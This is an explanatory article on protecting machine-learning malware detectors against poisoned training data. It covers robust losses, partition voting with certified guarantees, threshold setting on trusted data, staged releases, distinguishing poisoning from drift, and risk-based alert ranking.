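Some bad examples, especially poisoned files that resemble ordinary ones, get past every filter. A detector's owner can still limit the damage by training it so that a few examples cannot change its verdicts, and by releasing it so that a faulty version reaches few customers. These precautions have drawbacks, and some can raise the false-positive rate when the data is clean.

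### Reducing the pull of extreme errors

The loss function determines how much one example matters in training. The usual loss for a model that outputs probabilities is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. This loss has no upper limit. An alternative such as $1-q$ never exceeds 1, so it discounts extreme errors. The table shows how strongly an example pulls on its own score in one training step (the slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds):

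| Probability the model gives to the label | Pull with $-\ln q$ | Pull with $1-q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

If someone labels a harmless installer "malicious" and the model gives that label a probability of 1%, the example has almost no effect on training with the second loss. But the same is true of a correctly labelled example of new malware that the model scores at 1%, so the detector learns new attacks more slowly.

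Trimming goes further and leaves out the examples with the highest loss, say the worst 5%. The training program trains the model on the rest, recalculates every example's loss and chooses again which to leave out. Unlike a filter that runs once before training, trimming lets an example return if the model later fits it better.

Both methods work only if the model's predictions differ from the bad labels. In the faulty antivirus signature example, the correct labels have the higher loss, so trimming would remove them first.

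Owners can also give near-identical files less weight, as Yang and colleagues recommend. Suppose an attacker adds 100 poisoned variants of a program that has one correctly labelled copy. If all near-copies with the same label count as one example, the share labelled "malicious" falls from 99% to 50%. But if the program has 200 correctly labelled versions, the same rule raises that share from 33% to 50%, because it also reduces the weight of the correct examples.

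### Voting among models trained on separate data

Some robust training methods come with mathematical guarantees. Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that earlier guarantees mostly concern average accuracy and don't cover the verdict on a particular item. Their own method guarantees individual verdicts. It divides the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their votes. A hash function, which turns an example into a number, assigns each example to a part using only the example itself, so adding or deleting one changes only one part and at most one vote.

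If the winning verdict has $n_1$ votes and the other has $n_2$, and $k$ is odd so that no tie is possible, the verdict survives any

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

insertions or deletions, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 40 of 51 models call a file harmless and 11 call it malicious. Half the difference is 14.5, so no 14 inserted or deleted examples can change the verdict. Even if each one flips a different model, the file still wins by 26 votes to 25. A fifteenth could reverse the result. Altering or relabelling an existing example counts as one deletion and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only seven of those.

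The guarantee also applies to poisoned examples already in the training set. If there are 14 or fewer, the models would have reached the same verdict without them, whether that verdict is right or wrong. For example, if 40 models flag a harmless program, the detector would still flag it after 14 poisoned files were removed.

The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs:

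| Images | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| | | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| | | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| | | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

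More models allow larger margins in principle, but on the harder tasks the models became so weak that they disagreed more and the guarantee shrank. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) found a steeper loss of accuracy on 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. A single model reached 52.5% accuracy, a vote of three reached 35.9%, and a vote of 16 reached 18.3%. Training the 16 models took less time than training the single one, because Wang and Feizi made them smaller, but classifying images took six to eight times as long. A detector has only two classes to choose between, so it should lose less accuracy. An owner can estimate the loss by training one model on, say, a fiftieth of the data. If that model is far too inaccurate, 50 parts are probably too many.

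Voting can also help against more poison than the guarantee covers. A vote of 16 models can guarantee its result against at most eight changes to the training set. With 32 backdoored images in the set, the trigger worked 70% of the time on the single model and 23% of the time on the vote. Each of the 16 models saw only about two poisoned images, which was often too few to learn the trigger. This fits the finding by Souly and colleagues that a backdoor depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share. With 384 poisoned images, about 24 per model, the trigger worked 97% of the time.

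Yang and colleagues tested a vote of five models against Bi-Iocane, and the attack still usually succeeded. This is unsurprising, because five models can guarantee a verdict against at most two changes to the training data, and the attacker added 100 files per target. Guaranteeing a verdict against 100 added files would take at least 200 models in complete agreement. Their training set had roughly 156,000 clean files, so each model would have fewer than 800 to train on.

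Several papers have tried to improve this trade-off. If an attacker can change only labels, each model can learn from all the examples without their labels, and use the labels from its own part. With 50 models, this raised Levine and Feizi's accuracy on the photographs from 70% to 91%. It would not stop Bi-Iocane, which also changes files. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by letting the training sets overlap in a controlled way, and *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' internals to calculate the most damage that wrong labels can do. There may be little left to gain, however. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence,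 if its conjecture is true and the models learn from as few examples as possible.

### Voting on malware and spam

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, tried partition voting on security data. They trained up to 21 random forests (models that combine many decision trees) on Android malware and on spam, and flipped randomly chosen labels. These are the accuracies, averaged over five runs:

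| Labels flipped | Android, one forest | Android, 21 forests | Spam, one forest | Spam, 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.8% | 97.1% | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| 10% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 92.2% | 97.3% | 88.8% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 82.8% | 96.5% | 84.1% | 90.1% |

With voting, random noise barely affected the detectors, but when the labels were clean, voting more than doubled the errors on Android apps and nearly doubled them on spam. On spam, a single forest still did better than voting when 10% of the labels were wrong. Anisetti and colleagues reported accuracy on test sets with nearly equal classes, so the results do not show how many of the extra errors were false positives. They did not test a targeted attack or the formal guarantee.

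Voting is likely to reduce accuracy most on rare harmless software. If a training set contains 300 factory-control programs, each of 51 models gets about six. If it contains a small firm's only product once, 50 of the models are trained without it. Voting limits the influence of every training file, so it weakens the only correct example of a rare program as well as a poisoned file.

An owner who worries mainly about false positives can require more than a majority, which makes it harder for an attacker to get a harmless file flagged but easier to hide malware. Suppose the detector flags a file only if at least 45 of the 51 models call it malicious. A harmless file with 11 such votes stays unflagged after up to 33 insertions or deletions, compared with 14 under majority voting. But malware with 47 votes stays flagged after only up to two, compared with 21 under majority voting.

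### Setting the threshold on trusted data

A robustly trained detector still needs a threshold. The safest basis for choosing one is a trusted set, meaning examples whose labels and origin have been independently checked. To aim for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the owner scores 100,000 harmless files from this set and picks the threshold that 100 of the scores exceed. The owner should then measure the rate on different harmless files, because the threshold was chosen to fit the first ones. For example, a threshold just above the highest score in the first group would produce no false positives there, even if it produced many elsewhere.

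A small test cannot confirm a very low rate. If the true rate is $f$, the chance of finding no false positives among $n$ independent harmless items is $(1-f)^n$, or about $e^{-fn}$. This falls to 5% when $fn$ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about $3/n$. The limit is higher if the test does find false positives:

| False positives found | 95% upper limit on the rate | Items needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
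|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 775,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 1,700,000 |

A trusted set of 10,000 harmless files can therefore support a false positive rate no lower than 3 in 10,000, thirty times what Axelsson's site needed. Supporting the needed rate takes 300,000 items with no false alarms. A detector whose true rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of achieving that, and one ten times better has a 74% chance. Near-copies add less information than the formula assumes, because a detector usually gives 100 versions of one program the same verdict.

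Checking the origin of 300,000 files by hand would be impractical. Instead, the owner can run the detector on 300,000 files from customers' computers without blocking anything, and have analysts examine only the files it flags. Some of the unflagged files may be malware that the detector missed, but if 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, they hardly change the total number of harmless files.

Wrong labels in the test set can do much more harm. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 "benign" files are really malware, so some correct detections count towards the 100 false positives that the owner allows. With bell-curve scores that average 0 for harmless files and 4 for malware, as in the earlier poisoning example, the threshold changes as follows:

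| Test set | Threshold | Real false positives per 100,000 | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 3.09 | 100 | 82% |
| 100 typical malware files labelled benign | 3.44 | 29 | 71% |
| 100 blatant malware files labelled benign | about 4.26 | 1 | 40% |

In the last row, all 100 malware files score so high that the detector flags them at any reasonable threshold. They use up all the false positives the target allows, so the owner raises the threshold until almost no harmless file exceeds it. Malware in the set does even more harm when the target is stricter. With 100 typical malware files in the set and a target of 0.01%, the detector may flag only ten files, so it has to miss about 90% of malware instead of 39%.

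The repair takes little work. At the original threshold of 3.09, the detector flags about 182 of the "benign" files in the second row. Analysts who examine those would find the 82 malware files among them, and the owner could then set the threshold correctly.

Some owners choose a threshold by cost instead of a target rate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, escalate an alert when its probability of being malicious exceeds

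$$t^* = \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

where $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ that of a missed attack. If a miss costs ten times as much, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. In simulations on a public intrusion dataset, this reduced the total cost by orders of magnitude compared with a stricter threshold. No analysts took part, and the result depends on the assumed costs. The formula also needs scores that are true probabilities. If the owner adjusts the scores on mislabelled data, or on data with far more attacks than the SOC sees, the threshold will be wrong too.

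### Releasing a new version

Before releasing an update, the detector's owner can use it to scan a protected list of important harmless programs, such as operating-system files, printer software and common business applications, and hold the update back if it flags any of them. This test would have caught the poisoned detectors that flagged Kaspersky's scanning program. The test should include new versions of the programs that the detector has not trained on, since it may have memorised the old ones.

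A protected list can also override the detector on customers' computers. If the list identifies programs by cryptographic hash, it stops protecting a program when that program is updated. If it trusts everything with a publisher's digital signature, it covers updates but also lets through malware signed with a stolen key. Neither use helps a small firm whose product is not on the list, and such products are probably the easiest to get falsely flagged.

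Comparing the detector's new version with the previous one covers more software. The owner runs both on the same files and examines the verdicts that differ. Each version may flag 100 of 100,000 harmless files, and so have the same false-positive rate, even if the new version flags 40 files that the previous one did not. Sorting those 40 by program and publisher might show that 30 are versions of one payroll application.

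A staged release sends the update to a small share of customers first. If a program runs on 1 in 10,000 computers, a first stage of 10,000 computers has a 63% chance of including one that runs it. A 95% chance takes 30,000 computers, by the same arithmetic as the $3/n$ rule. If the update wrongly flags another program that runs on 2% of a million computers, a first stage of 1% would expose about 200 of them to the false positive instead of 20,000. The delay leaves other customers without protection against the newest malware. A staged release also rarely reveals missed attacks, because nobody complains about them.

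If an update goes wrong, the owner can roll back to the previous version, provided he kept it with its threshold. He then has to restore any files that the faulty version quarantined. He also has to remove the suspect training data, or the next update will repeat the error. Going back one version does not help if the poison arrived several versions ago.

After release, a detector's total number of false positives can hide a targeted attack. Suppose it scans a million harmless files a day and wrongly flags 1,000. An attacker then makes it flag a payroll program that appears 40 times a day. The total rises by 40 to 1,040, hardly more than its normal random variation of about 32, but the program's false-positive rate goes from 0% to 100%.

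Tracking each program separately produces some warnings by chance. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a program scanned 40 times a day has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of three or more independent false positives that day. A detector's owner who tracks 10,000 of these programs and investigates at three false positives would get roughly one chance warning every ten days. Since copies of a program usually get the same verdict, a harmless program that the detector was poisoned to flag would reach three almost immediately. The owner still needs customers' complaints or analysts' checks to learn that the flagged files are harmless.

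### Telling poisoning from drift

When false positives rise, either the harmless software has changed or the detector has. The owner can separate these by testing old and new versions of the detector on old and new trusted files. For example, the false-positive rates might be:

| What changed | Old detector, old files | Old detector, new files | New detector, old files |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmless software | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
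| The detector's training data | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The first row indicates concept drift. The second shows that an update caused the problem, but not that anyone poisoned it. A faulty antivirus signature or a gap in the newest data would produce the same figures, and a real change in attackers' behaviour might too. For example, if criminals begin to use a legitimate remote-support program, the new detector will learn from correctly labelled attacks to flag that program, even in old files.

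Retraining without a suspect source can show that the source caused the error, but proving intent takes evidence about the files themselves, such as the doctored copy that Microsoft found in the printer-software case. Yang and colleagues advise extra checks, such as running a file in isolation, when antivirus engines give conflicting verdicts on it or its label changes suddenly. These signs also fit new malware that vendors are just learning to recognise, so they are reasons to investigate a file rather than reject it.

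Comparing detector versions works less well against slow poisoning, because last week's detector may be almost as damaged as this week's. Keeping versions from several months ago helps, although drift will cause them to make more mistakes. A backdoor makes the versions' results differ only if the test files contain its trigger.

### Ranking the alerts that remain

A SOC that cannot fix its detector can at least choose which alerts to read first. In risk-based alerting, which needs no training data, experts write rules that score each alert according to what else has happened. Three different warnings about one computer on the same day, for example, count for more than the same warning three times. Companies had reported large improvements from the method before Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues published what they describe as its first systematic evaluation, *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate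 Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, in September 2026.

They combined five signs of risk in a weighted average. The variety of alerts on one machine within about an hour had the most weight, followed by the number of alerts within about a minute. The severity assigned by the detection rule, the rarity of the alert and its irregular timing had less weight. Across eight datasets, a real alert ranked above a false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% when they ranked alerts by severity alone. They took the weights for each dataset from the other seven, so they did not tune the method on its test data.

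For the two datasets in which real alerts were rarest, they also counted how many an analyst would find by reading only the top tenth:

| Dataset | Real alerts | False alerts | Real alerts found by risk | Real alerts found by severity | Precision in the top tenth by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIT-ADS Suricata | 44 | 9,142 | 43 | 28.6 | 4.7% |
| DEDALE Sigma | 51 | 1,768 | 50 | 7.7 | 27% |

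Analysts could skip nine tenths of the alerts and miss one real alert in each dataset, but most of the alerts they read would still be false.

This evidence is better than company anecdotes but much weaker than a test in a working SOC. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, and the eighth combined a real company's activity with a staged attack. Four lasted less than two hours. The best version has to wait about half an hour to score an alert because it uses alerts that arrive later. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 92% to 75%, barely above severity ranking. The drop was smaller on the four datasets that lasted several days, where the average was 89%, compared with 71% for severity ranking. No analysts took part, so the study couldn't measure whether better ranking reduces fatigue.

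Ranking alerts reduces workload but does not repair a detector that learned from bad data. If poisoning makes the detector flag a harmless payroll program once a day on each computer, the variety score will probably push those alerts down the list. If the program sets off 50 alerts in a minute, the score for the number of alerts will push them up. Either way, a product that quarantines files automatically will still remove the program. Ranking also cannot recover attacks the detector missed, because they produce no alerts. If analysts never read the lowest-ranked nine tenths of alerts, the owner should leave those alerts unlabelled instead of recording them as "benign".
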